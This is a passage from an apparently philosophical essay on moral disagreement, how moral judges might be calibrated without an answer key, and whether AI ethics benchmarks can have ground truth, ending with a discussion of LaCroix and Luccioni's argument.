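1. A subject is fully objective only if every disagreement about it must involve some shortcoming.
2. Jane and Eric could disagree about the farm without either of them having a shortcoming.
3. So ethics isn't fully objective.

The argument requires only that such a disagreement is possible, so no study is needed to show that one exists. It is also compatible with moral truth. Wright thinks claims about a subject that lacks cognitive command can still be true in a modest sense, roughly as it can be true that a joke is funny. Enoch notes that Wright introduced the test to clarify what realists and their opponents disagree about, not to prove either side right.

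Enoch examines a similar argument, which concludes that there is no objective fact wherever faultless disagreement is possible, meaning disagreement in which neither side has a shortcoming. He thinks its defenders have trouble saying what counts as a shortcoming. If only contradicting yourself counts, Jane and Eric could easily disagree without a shortcoming, but so could a geologist and someone with a consistent theory that the Earth is flat, and there is still a fact about the Earth's shape. If every false belief counts, then anyone who says that neither Jane nor Eric has a shortcoming is assuming that neither believes anything false, which the argument was supposed to prove. A useful definition has to fall between these extremes, and Enoch suggests bad logic and missing evidence as the central cases.

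He then describes John and Joan, both clever, careful and sober, who work through the same complicated calculation and get different results. We see no sign that either has slipped, but because we already believe that a calculation has one right result, we conclude that at least one of them made a mistake. A realist can reason in the same way about Jane and Eric. If there is one right answer about the farm, at least one of them has missed something, even if nobody can say what. So the claim that neither has a shortcoming is plausible only to someone who isn't already a realist.

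This protects realists from refutation, but the comparison is less helpful to people who haven't made up their minds. We believe that calculations have one right result partly because people who check them nearly always agree in the end. If people never agreed on long calculations, however often they repeated them, we might begin to doubt that those calculations had one right result. Enoch partly agrees. He says that an apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism for a person who starts out neutral, and that realists should explain why it looks faultless.

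One explanation is that Jane has an ability that Eric lacks, as someone with perfect pitch can name notes that other people can't. William Tolhurst, who argued in 1987 that even possible disagreement threatens moral knowledge, thought this was the best reply to his argument. But he said that realists who gave it would have a lot left to explain. We can check whether someone has perfect pitch by playing notes on a piano, but it isn't clear how we would test for an ability like Jane's.

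### McGrath's argument that we lack knowledge

McGrath's 2008 argument allows that one of them may be right. In her example, you and your friend Alice plan to catch a train. You think it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and she thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that she used an old timetable, you can go on trusting your memory. But if you have no more reason to think that she has made a mistake than that you have, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right. McGrath reasons similarly about ethics:

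1. If someone denies what you believe, and you have no more reason to think that she is in error than that you are, then your belief isn't knowledge.
2. On controversial moral questions, such as whether it is permissible to eat meat, we have no more reason to think that our opponents are in error than that we are.
3. So our beliefs about these questions aren't knowledge.

Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, adds that your reason for thinking the other person is wrong has to be independent of the dispute. If you and Alice disagree about when a train leaves, you can't say that she must be wrong because it leaves at a quarter past. Likewise, if Jane and Eric disagree about whether pigs matter, Jane can't say that Eric must be wrong because pigs matter.

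The principle about knowledge belongs to a family of views called conciliationism, on which we should become less confident when we find that an epistemic peer (someone as likely as we are to be right about the question) disagrees with us. Defenders of the rival steadfast view think that a peer's disagreement alone rarely requires this. Some say that if Jane has reasoned well and Eric hasn't, she has good grounds for her belief and he doesn't, even if nobody else can tell. That is harder to accept about the train, because even if you had read the timetable perfectly, you would be unwise to arrive at ten past without checking.

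Only the claim about controversial questions sets ethics apart from other subjects. McGrath allows that people can know things that others deny, for example when there is a wide consensus or when the experts agree. We can identify expert weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather. She argues that we can't identify moral experts this way because we would need an independent check on their judgments, and nobody has one that isn't controversial.

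Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that we can have reason to distrust some people's judgment without being able to identify experts. McGrath has accepted that abolitionists, for example, had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' views. They didn't need a list of moral truths to see this, because financial interests distort people's beliefs about other subjects as well. McGrath asked whether there is any *current* controversy in which one side clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments. Sherman tentatively argues that there is, and suggests same-sex marriage and equality between men and women as examples.

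Sherman also points out that if everyone is our peer, we should follow large majorities. Despite some doubts, Sherman sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it wrong. Treating them all as peers would mean becoming highly confident of the opposite view. Most ethicists condemn factory-farmed meat, while most of the public accepts eating meat, so Jane should become more confident in her view if she counts only ethicists and less confident if she counts everyone. McGrath thinks we can't tell whether ethicists are experts, so she can't tell Jane to listen only to them.

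Sherman's reply works well against a pig farmer with a financial stake in the answer. It doesn't help Jane much against Eric, because we have supposed that he reasons well and has no stake in it. McGrath's conclusion about them is therefore plausible but modest. It concerns what they know now, and Jane could come to know that she was right if she found an independent reason to think Eric was mistaken.

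### Is careful reflection unreliable?

Sampson discusses a wider argument by the philosopher Justin Horn. Suppose a hundred people use reflective equilibrium without making a mistake, and half condemn the farm while the other half excuse it. If there is a fact about whether the farm is wrong, the method has led fifty people to a false belief. Horn argues that if this happened on many questions, the method would be unreliable for many people, and nobody would be justified in trusting the results without a special reason to think it worked in their own case. He applies this to all moral beliefs, including uncontroversial ones.

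Horn's conclusion seems too broad. A thermometer that is unreliable above 80 degrees may still be reliable at room temperature, and reflective equilibrium may likewise be reliable about cruelty to cats but not about pig farms. Horn could reply that agreement about cats doesn't show that people are right, since they might share mistaken intuitions. But he would need a reason to suspect those intuitions, and disagreement about pigs is only a weak reason.

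### Do these arguments prove too much?

People also disagree about subjects where most of us believe there are facts, such as the age of the Earth. Mackie answered that scientists disagree because they have too little evidence and have to speculate. This explanation doesn't fit Jane and Eric, who already have the evidence.

Philosophy is a closer comparison. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which at least half favoured the same answer on only 14 of the 30 questions. If lasting disagreement among experts shows that there are no moral facts, it seems to show that there are no facts about free will or the existence of numbers either. Shafer-Landau finds this implausible, because either we have free will or we don't. Leiter thinks the best explanation of philosophers' long disagreement about the foundations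 of ethics is that there are no moral facts, and he is willing to say the same about much of philosophy.

Leiter's answer raises a further difficulty, because his own argument is part of philosophy. It relies on a claim about what best explains lasting disagreement, which philosophers dispute. He replies that this dispute is recent, and Sampson answers that we would then have to wait and see whether philosophers ever agree. Also, if there are no facts in metaphysics or the theory of knowledge, there is no fact about whether Leiter's claim is correct. Enoch raises a similar problem for anyone who argues from faultless disagreement. It would be odd to hold that a person can reject the equality of men and women without any shortcoming, but can't reject an argument about disagreement without one.

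McGrath's principle has the same problem, since many able philosophers reject conciliationism. Conciliationists who apply their view to itself should stop being confident that it is true. David Christensen, a conciliationist, accepts this and points out that the view may still be true. Adam Elga argues that conciliationism should not apply to itself, because any method for forming beliefs has to require complete confidence in itself. Otherwise, it could require people not to follow it. Christensen replies that we would have to think ourselves infallible, or very lucky, to be that certain of the method.

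Jason Decker and Daniel Groll raise a different objection, that McGrath's principle would rule out some knowledge outside ethics. In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle in her magazine column. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. Vos Savant said that the contestant should switch, because her first choice would be right only one time in three. Many people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to say that this was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about 1,000 schools had tried the game. Decker and Groll think that vos Savant knew the answer all along. Cosker-Rowland defends McGrath by adding exceptions, including one for arguments that opponents haven't answered. This exception seems a natural way to preserve vos Savant's claim to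 knowledge, but it wouldn't help Jane, because she and Eric have been answering each other's arguments for years.

Self-defeat is a serious problem for anyone who wants to *prove* that there is no moral truth or knowledge. But as Sampson says, it doesn't show that these conclusions are false, and it gives Jane little reassurance. If a doctor tells a patient that none of the hospital's doctors is reliable, the patient can't simply take the doctor's word for it, but it would be strange to feel better about the hospital. Singh's version also helps realists less than they might hope. Singh argues that if disagreement shows that there are no objective facts about which metaethical theory is correct, then anti-realism isn't objectively true. By the same reasoning, realism wouldn't be objectively true either.

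### Questions without a determinate answer

Realists needn't claim that every moral question has a determinate answer, so they can say that some disagreements never end because the questions have none. Shafer-Landau developed this suggestion in the 1990s. One source of indeterminacy is vagueness, as with the slice of bacon accepted out of politeness. Another is that some values may have no common measure, so that two options aren't equally good even though neither is better.

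Vagueness is a poor explanation of the fiercest disputes, because thoughtful people would notice it and become less certain. This objection is weaker if the explanation is instead that the conflicting values have no common measure. Someone who cares deeply about one value may not notice that it can't be weighed against another, and so could be confident even if the question had no answer.

Enoch's stronger objection is that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who think it definitely permissible and people who think it definitely wrong are all mistaken. The realist wanted to explain how one of two intelligent, informed people could be in error, and now has to explain how both could be. Enoch also warns that if indeterminacy explained most serious moral disputes, few determinate moral truths would be left for realists to defend.

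In this case, Jane and Eric would both be in error unless they became less certain. Neither would have to accept the other's view, but each would have to stop insisting that the other's answer was wrong.

### Parfit's hope of agreement

Parfit rejected the assumption that moral disagreement will never end, and thought it too early to give up hope of agreement. In 1984 he suggested that religion had held back moral inquiry much as it held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution.

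In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters and what we have reason to do if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He didn't think truth consists in such agreement, but he held that if we had strong reason to expect deep conflict even in these conditions, it would be hard to keep believing that we can recognise moral truths by intuition.

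Parfit's main evidence was an argument that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong: Kant's ethics, Scanlon's theory about principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the view that we should follow the rules with the best consequences. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If he was right, philosophers who seem to disagree about the foundations of ethics may disagree less than Leiter supposes. But Parfit had to revise each theory to make them agree, and defenders of the originals needn't accept his revisions. His version of Kant's theory also tells us to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose. Pigs can't choose principles, so philosophers could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much the pigs count.

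### Rawls's burdens of judgment

Rawls expected reasonable disagreement to continue for as long as people are free to think for themselves, and he didn't infer that there is no truth. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he explained why, by listing what he called the burdens of judgment. These are difficulties that lead reasonable people to different conclusions even when they all reason well. They include the following:

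- The evidence on a question may be complex and point in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter may give them different weight. Jane and Eric both think that suffering counts and that pleasure counts.
- Concepts such as "serious suffering" and "small benefit" are vague, so people have to interpret them.
- People's experience over their whole lives affects how they weigh moral considerations, and in a modern society their experiences differ widely.
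- There are often considerations of different kinds on both sides, and it is hard to reach an overall judgment.

Jane and Eric agree on the facts, so the point about evidence doesn't apply to them, but the other points do. None of these points involves a failure to reason properly, so a person who has done nothing unreasonable can still be in error, like one of the two doctors with the scan.

Rawls made the political argument that, because reasonable people will always disagree about religion and the best way to live, it is unreasonable for some of them to use state power to impose their whole outlook on the others. People can accept this without thinking that the others are right, or that nobody is. Enoch cites a passage from 1980 in which Rawls denies that moral scepticism or relativism follows from disagreement that can't be resolved.

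The burdens of judgment don't support realism either. If there were no moral facts, people would still have different experiences, weigh considerations differently, and disagree in much the same way. The burdens also don't answer McGrath. Rawls thought Jane could acknowledge them and still believe the farm is wrong. But she would have to admit that they affect her judgment as much as Eric's, so she can't cite them as a reason to think he is the one in error.

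### What each argument would rule out

If these arguments are sound, they give negative answers to different questions.

| Argument | Question it would answer "no" | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie's argument from relativity | Fact, for every moral question | Whether people should go on using moral language |
| The argument from convergence | Fact, for questions on which people would never agree | Facts that people would agree on, such as the wrongness of burning cats |
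| The argument from cognitive command | Fact, in the full sense that realists want | Truth in a more modest sense |
| McGrath's argument | Access, for controversial questions and for now | Whether there is a fact, and whether someone could come to know it |
| Horn's argument | Method, if careful reflection is the best one we have | Whether there is a fact |

If there is no fact, there is nothing to know and no answer for a method to find. But McGrath's argument shows that whether people know the answer can also depend on whether they have a way to check their judgment. She concludes that Jane and Eric lack knowledge partly because nobody can confirm which of them is the better judge. If they had an uncontroversial way to check, as they have for a weather forecaster, one of them might have good reason to think the other was mistaken, and they could go on disagreeing without both lacking knowledge.

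## How to test a moral judge when there is no answer key

Anyone can score a weather forecaster without knowing meteorology. If she announced a 70% chance of rain on fifty days last year, it should have rained on about 35 of them, and the scorer only has to check whether it did. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath said that cobblers are just as easy to compare. They may have rival theories of shoemaking, but a customer can see whose shoes last. She could think of no similar way to compare Korsgaard with Peter Singer, who thinks that suffering is what fundamentally matters. Their theories and verdicts differ, and we would have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them judges better.

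McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents the lack of recognised moral experts as a difficulty for realists. If there are moral facts that aren't obvious, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be as natural as deferring to a geographer. But as expressivists point out, it would be odd to condemn eating bacon only because a professor says it's wrong, though it isn't odd to turn left because a friend has a better sense of direction. Relativists can say that there is no shared moral fact for the professor to be better at finding. Realists can say that moral experts may exist but are very hard to identify.

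### A moral expert's credentials

Singer has proposed five marks of a moral expert: she reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, knows the relevant facts and has time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who has paid attention in an introductory course would qualify as an expert. Philosophy professors have all five marks to a high degree and still contradict each other, so some of them must be wrong.

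In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that a moral expert must know much more than that there is something wrong with lying, breaking promises and hurting people, since nearly everyone knows that. Other people must also have good reason to trust her advice. Cholbi thinks the expert needs to know the correct moral theory, both to advise people and to make up her own mind.

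A moral expert's credentials are hard to check, because someone who can't tell whether eating meat is wrong probably can't tell which moral theory is correct. Cholbi has called this the credentials problem. Anyone who can tell whose moral advice is right doesn't need an expert. Navigation is different, because a person with no sense of direction can still notice which friend always gets him to the station.

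McGrath thinks that ethics differs from navigation only in degree. If moral philosophers made a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might be able to identify the experts. Ethics also gets some indirect feedback, since unrest in a society is evidence that the society is unjust. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that ethicists who advise hospitals can be experts, but describes the lack of good feedback as a central obstacle. A family might say a year later that they were glad they took an ethicist's advice, but their gratitude is weak evidence, because the right decision sometimes leaves people worse off, as when someone tells a painful truth. Feedback is weaker still for Jane's claim, because the animals that suffer most of the harm can't complain about the advice.

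### Cummins and the telescope

A person who trusts her own moral judgment also needs some reason to think it is reliable. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that reflective equilibrium has the same form as ordinary scientific method, with intuitions in place of observations, and gets its authority from this resemblance. But scientists can calibrate their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether his telescope had produced them. Cummins said the proper response was to point it at an object of known size, shape and distance and see how the telescope distorted these features.

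Cummins thought that nobody could do this for intuitions. As Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains, he held that the test would need a set of answers that

- covers the same subject;
- doesn't come from intuitions;
- doesn't come from any other source that itself needs calibrating; and
- doesn't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees.

Cummins concluded that only a complete theory of a subject would let us check our intuitions about it. But anyone with such a theory could get the answers from it and would not need intuitions.

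Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An optician who checks a patient's eyes with a letter chart relies on her own eyes, and anyone who has checked hers relied on his own. Galileo's contemporaries also knew the sizes and distances of things on Earth only by looking and measuring.

That is a good objection to Cummins's rule, but it doesn't show that we can check moral judgment as well as we can check eyesight. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that we can check sight against touch, and that intuitions don't seem to divide into separate kinds that we could check against each other. Irikefe rightly replies that touch needs calibrating too, but sight and touch tend to go wrong in different ways, so when they agree, it is unlikely that both are mistaken. Jane can see the bars of the crate and also feel them, but she has no second sense for checking whether the farm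 is wrong.

### Evolution as a reason to doubt the judges

Even if we can't test a judge, we may know enough about her background to distrust her. Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce think that, if realism is true, evolution gives us this kind of reason to distrust everyone's moral judgment.

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, compares the moral sense with eyesight. Animals that saw food and predators where they really were had a better chance of surviving, so we should expect evolution to have made eyesight fairly accurate. Scientists give a different account of the moral sense, which helped small groups of hunter-gatherers to cooperate. It could have done that whether or not it gave them true beliefs about moral facts that exist independently of us. Koon sets out the argument roughly like this:

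1. We have good reason to think that evolution selected our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs.
2. If so, and if realism is true, the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm that it is reliable by a method that isn't open to the same doubt.
3. We have no such method.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs aren't justified.
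5. So if realism is true, our moral beliefs aren't justified.

Koon hopes that people who accept this will give up realism and keep their moral beliefs.

Koon uses a story about aliens to argue that events in the distant past can affect whether our beliefs are justified today, which some philosophers deny. The aliens feel obliged to keep out of certain regions of their planet. Asked why, they say that the regions are forbidden, and their philosophers argue about whether other duties can ever override this one. Then scientists from Earth discover that these regions once contained deposits of radioactive thorium. They suggest that evolution favoured aliens who stayed away, because the radiation altered the genes that the others passed on. Koon thinks that the aliens could not reasonably go on believing exactly as before once they heard this, which is hard to dispute.

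One realist reply, in the spirit of Moore, is that we are more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any premise in Koon's argument, so we should reject a premise. Enoch instead suggests that evolution happened to push us towards true moral beliefs, since survival is generally good. Koon thinks both replies fail if evidence that a faculty is reliable must be independent of that faculty. The aliens could also say that they are certain the regions are forbidden, or that evolution luckily steered them away from places that really are forbidden.

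The independence requirement is also a problem for Koon. The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that if we may not assume anything about right and wrong, we can't tell whether a moral sense that evolved for cooperation would lead us towards the moral truth or away from it. Her reply makes it harder to conclude that our judgments are unreliable, but gives no evidence that they are reliable.

The argument also doesn't favour either Jane or Eric. She can say that a sense that evolved to help people cooperate with each other would have overlooked pigs even if pigs mattered. He can say that pity evolved to protect human children, and that Jane's pity for pigs is a side effect.

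### Errors we can find without knowing the answer

If a yes-or-no question has one correct answer and a hundred judges split 60 to 40, either forty or sixty of them are wrong. The split limits how accurate the judges can be as a group, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

The PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about eating animals. If one of its three main answers is correct for everyone, about 44% of the philosophers favoured a wrong answer even if the most popular one is right, and about three-quarters did if the least popular one is right.

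We can also look for judges who contradict themselves. Suppose we randomly split a large group in two and ask everyone whether an act is permissible, but have one half consider a more shocking case first. In that half 50% say yes, and in the other half 70% do. Because the split was random, we can infer that at least about 20% of people would have answered differently in the other half. Whichever answer is right, each of those people is wrong in one of the two conditions, so the average error rate across the conditions is at least about 10%.

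Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have tested philosophers for errors of this kind, using cases such as the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. People who accept turning the switch but condemn the push may appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which says, roughly, that causing a death can be permissible as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it.

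In the first study of *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave people pairs of cases in different orders. Each pair concerned double effect, the difference between doing harm and letting it happen, or moral luck (whether we should blame people more when their actions happen to turn out badly). *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, lists the participants as 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside universities, and the outcome as the number of pairs they judged equivalent.

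The order of the cases affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This suggests that the philosophers' reactions to cases were also changing their principles, which is worrying for anyone who thinks philosophers use principles to correct those reactions.

To see whether more reflection would help, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to think of other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This reduced neither order effects nor framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same outcome depending on whether the question mentions the people who will be saved or the people who will die. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics.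 In an earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, they reported that even people who said they were experts on these issues did no better. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

Tobia et al. point out that anyone who defends philosophers as better judges has to show both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence them less. These studies are strong evidence against the second claim, at least for puzzles like the trolley problem.

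The studies are much weaker evidence against moral judgment in general, because philosophers invented many of these puzzles to be hard. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reports that order affects judgments of marginal cases but not of others, and that people will make a later verdict stricter, but not more lenient, to match an earlier one. The paper also reports signs that journals published positive results more readily than negative ones, but treats the order effect as probably real. The evidence that disgust makes people judge more harshly is much weaker, and several attempts to replicate those studies have failed.

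When the order of the cases changes people's verdicts, some of those verdicts are wrong. This is true even if considering a shocking case first can teach people something and improve their verdicts, because then the people who saw the cases in the other order gave the worse answer. A judge who never changes her verdicts isn't necessarily accurate either, since she might simply excuse everything.

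### Why agreement can't tell a good panel from a bad one

Judges can be stable and agree with each other but still usually be wrong. Suppose two panels of three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, where the correct answer is yes for half and no for the rest. Each judge is right 80% of the time on the first panel and 20% of the time on the second. Once we fix the correct answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The judges on the second panel will then agree with each other about as often as those on the first.

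| | Each judge right 80% of the time | Each judge right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Exactly two right | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% |
| Exactly one right | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% | 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 38.4% |
| None right | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |
| **Unanimous** | **52%** | **52%** |
| **Majority right** | **89.6%** | **10.4%** |

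The judges are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong, so each panel is unanimous 52% of the time. But the first panel's majority is right on nearly nine questions in ten, and the second panel's on about one in ten.

Someone without the answers sees only yeses and noes. On either panel, all three judges say yes to 26% of the questions, all three say no to another 26%, and each of the six possible split votes occurs 8% of the time. Asking more questions therefore wouldn't help tell the two panels apart.

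We can see the same thing by trying to work out the judges' accuracy from how often they agree. If two independent judges are each right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

On both panels, any two judges agree on 68% of the questions. Setting the formula equal to 0.68 gives two solutions, p = 0.8 and p = 0.2.

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating accuracy from agreement when several people, such as doctors, have classified the same items and nobody knows the true classifications. The method starts with a guess at the answers, perhaps the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor is wrong. It then makes a better guess by giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. This is useful for finding the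 one careless doctor on a good panel. But if we applied the method to the second panel, starting from the majority's answers, it would estimate that each judge was right about 80% of the time. Swapping yes and no in all the estimated answers, and changing 80% to 20%, would fit the votes equally well. Users choose between the two solutions by assuming that most of the judges do better than chance.

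Anthropologists use a similar approach, cultural consensus theory, to find out what a community believes and how well each person they interview knows those beliefs. In the basic version, they assume that everyone draws on the same shared beliefs and that people guess when they don't know an answer, so nobody does worse than chance on average. This is a sensible assumption when the ground truth is what the community believes, because most members can hardly be wrong about that.

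In ethics, a realist would need a reason to think that the judges do better than chance about facts that don't depend on what anyone believes, and Street and Joyce ask realists to defend that assumption. A realist could reply that it would be very strange for anyone to be wrong 80% of the time about everything, since a person would need to be in contact with the truth to avoid it so consistently. This is persuasive for moral questions as a whole, but less so for a group of questions that depend on one false assumption. Judges in a slave-owning society who took it for granted that slaves didn't matter could have reasoned well and still been wrong about nearly every question concerning slaves. Eric's judgments about farm animals would be wrong in the same way if pigs matter, and Jane's would be if they don't.

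The calculation also assumes that the judges are independent, but people in the same society learn their moral views from similar sources. Suppose all three judges repeat what the same teacher told them. They will always agree, so the formula will imply that they are always right or always wrong, even if the teacher, and therefore each judge, is right 60% of the time.

### Using clear cases as the key

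We could tell the two panels apart if we could use agreed cases as the answer key. A panel whose members usually said it was fine to burn cats for fun would fail. Cummins objected that there is no point in testing people on questions everyone already agrees about, including the person being tested. But if Jane and Eric want a third person to settle their dispute, they don't know beforehand how she will answer, and they can reject her if she excuses cruelty to children. This test would also screen out Street's Caligula.

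Passing a test on clear questions is less informative than failing one. Suppose a judge gets all of ninety clear questions right and only two of ten hard ones. She is right 92% of the time overall, but on the hard questions we would do better to believe the opposite of what she says.

Jonathan Weinberg and several colleagues use the term "extrapolative calibration" for what we would need to extend the result to harder questions. We need correct answers for part of the subject and an account of how the instrument works that gives us reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Irikefe reports that they thought philosophers had not yet found answers and an account that fit together in this way.

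Irikefe thinks that philosophers do have such an account. On his view, people judge philosophers' examples with the same abilities they use to judge everyday conduct, so if those abilities are reliable in daily life, they should be reliable about the examples too. He limits this to examples that could easily happen, though they may be new to us. We should be wary of intuitions about people who step into a teleporter and come out as two, because nothing in daily life has prepared us for them.

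This is a reasonable defence of much of what philosophers do, but it doesn't help with the farm example. Buying bacon is very ordinary, so Irikefe's limit gives us no reason to distrust either Jane or Eric. Both are good judges of everyday kindness and cruelty, and the account implies that both should be reliable about buying bacon too. If there is one right answer, the account is wrong about at least one of them.

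Galileo's critics used a similar gap to question his telescope. The philosopher Edouard Machery points out that Galileo had calibrated it against things like towers, and that the Moon might have differed from them in some way that mattered. People have since been to the Moon and confirmed that it has mountains, but nobody can check a moral claim about pigs by direct observation.

A more demanding answer key would use questions that people once found hard and have since settled. McGrath suggests a version for two people. Suppose Jane and Eric have disagreed about ten other moral questions, and after further thought Eric has come to agree with Jane on eight of them and she has come to agree with him on one. Eric then has some reason to think Jane is more likely to be right about the pigs. This evidence would be independent of their dispute about the pigs, as McGrath's argument about controversial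 beliefs requires, but it would be weaker if Jane is simply more persuasive or more stubborn.

Historians could do the same for schools of thought. Jeremy Bentham defended the interests of animals and John Stuart Mill the rights of women when few others did, and both were utilitarians. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether this is evidence that utilitarians are good moral judges. She agreed that it counts in their favour, but said we would also have to check the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. A fair comparison would also include what each school got wrong. The answer key would still be our present judgments, so a utilitarian who defended something we now condemn could reply that he was right and we haven't realized it yet.

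### What would count as confirmation on each view

What a good record shows depends on what makes a moral verdict correct.

| View | What would confirm that a judge is reliable |
|---|---|
| Realism, if moral facts are natural facts | Her verdicts match measurements of the right natural property, once we know which property that is |
| Realism, if moral facts cause nothing | She gets the self-evident cases right, has no detectable bias, and doesn't change her verdicts with the order of the cases |
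| Constructivism | Other people carry out the procedure separately and get the results that she predicted |
| Relativism | She predicts what the members of the group will say once they know the facts and have thought about what their standards imply |
| Expressivism | As we improve by standards that we endorse, we keep coming round to her verdicts |
| Error theory | She rejects every claim that ascribes a moral property, and the error theory is true |

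A constructivist who thinks that everyone's reasoning leads to the same results can treat a moral judge much like someone doing long division. McGrath says that some people would carry out the procedure better than others, so there could be experts at it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* concludes from this that such constructivists, Korsgaard included, also have to explain why deferring to a moral expert seems odd. Checking a judge in this way would show how well she carries out the procedure, but not whether the procedure ought to include the pigs.

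Agreement is most informative for relativists. If nine out of ten well-informed members of Jane's town condemn the farm after thinking it over, that is good evidence about the town's standards, even if they all had the same teacher, because the standards may have come from her. A 60 to 40 split might mean that the minority has misapplied the town's standards, or that the town has two sets of standards and nobody has made a mistake.

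Expressivists have their own reason to care about order effects. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested presumably don't want the order of two examples to decide their opinions, so they can count a change caused by the order as a fault by their own standards, without needing a moral fact to compare it with.

Error theorists can't use the clear cases as an answer key. They think a judge who condemns cruelty in every one of these cases is mistaken each time, even though everyone else would give that judge a perfect score.

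## What evaluators of AI systems use in place of moral ground truth

Researchers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. To test whether a program can recognise animals, for example, a researcher collects labelled photographs and counts how often the program's answers match the labels. The labels serve as the ground truth, and anyone who doubts one can check it against the photograph.

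Testing moral judgment in the same way requires labels for moral questions. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argued in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can supply these labels, so a benchmark for ethics is impossible.

### Is an ethics benchmark impossible?

In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni argue roughly like this:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with a ground truth.
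2. So anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them.
3. Philosophers dispute this, so researchers can't take it for granted.
4. In practice the labels record people's opinions, which are only a stand-in for moral facts.
5. So a high score shows that a system agrees with those opinions, and doesn't show that it is ethical.

The main example in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide, for instance, whether a driverless car in an unavoidable accident should kill its passengers or some pedestrians. If a carmaker tested its software against the players' answers, scored well, and advertised its car as the most ethical on the road, it would have shown only that the car does what players, on average, said they would prefer. LaCroix calls this a sociological fact standing in for a moral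 one. He adds that philosophers never meant dilemmas to work as test questions. Philippa Foot devised the trolley problem while thinking about abortion, and philosophers compare such cases to find out why people react to them differently. The comparison doesn't establish which reaction is correct.

These five steps are convincing, but "impossible" is a much stronger conclusion. It doesn't follow from disagreement, because people can disagree forever about a question that has an answer. LaCroix and Luccioni rely on the possibility that realism is false, in which case they say there is no matter of fact to measure a system against. But for a relativist, a group's standards are a ground truth, and for a constructivist, so is the outcome of the right procedure. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that someone could benchmark social conventions, but reply that people who claim to measure ethics have something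 more objective in mind. This is a fair objection to what researchers claim for their benchmarks, but researchers can still make more modest claims.

They also consider the objection that a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, although unicorns don't exist, so perhaps a program could learn to sort right from wrong even if there are no moral facts. They answer that the pictures are real, and that people can have accurate data about unicorns because they agree on what counts as one. But by that reasoning, accurate data requires agreement rather than the existence of the thing, and people do agree that it is wrong to burn cats for fun.

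The argument is strongest when applied to the labels used to score AI systems. Nobody can supply labels for contested moral questions that all sides accept, even if moral realism is true. Evaluators can get such labels for clear questions, but a good score on those is little evidence of how a system will do on hard ones, as is also true of human judges.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that scoring a system's ethics is impossible even if there are moral facts, because no set of test questions can cover the world's endless situations, and in ethics a rare situation can be disastrous. Driving tests and medical examinations have the same problem, which limits how far we should trust a score but doesn't make scoring impossible.

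The paper's position seems to have softened. According to the outline in the 2022 draft, the paper would use metaethics to show why ethics can't be benchmarked. According to the 2025 outline, it will show that researchers often take contested claims about ethics for granted. The abstract still calls benchmarking ethics "impossible", but the newer outline better describes what the paper proves.

### Conformity to stated values

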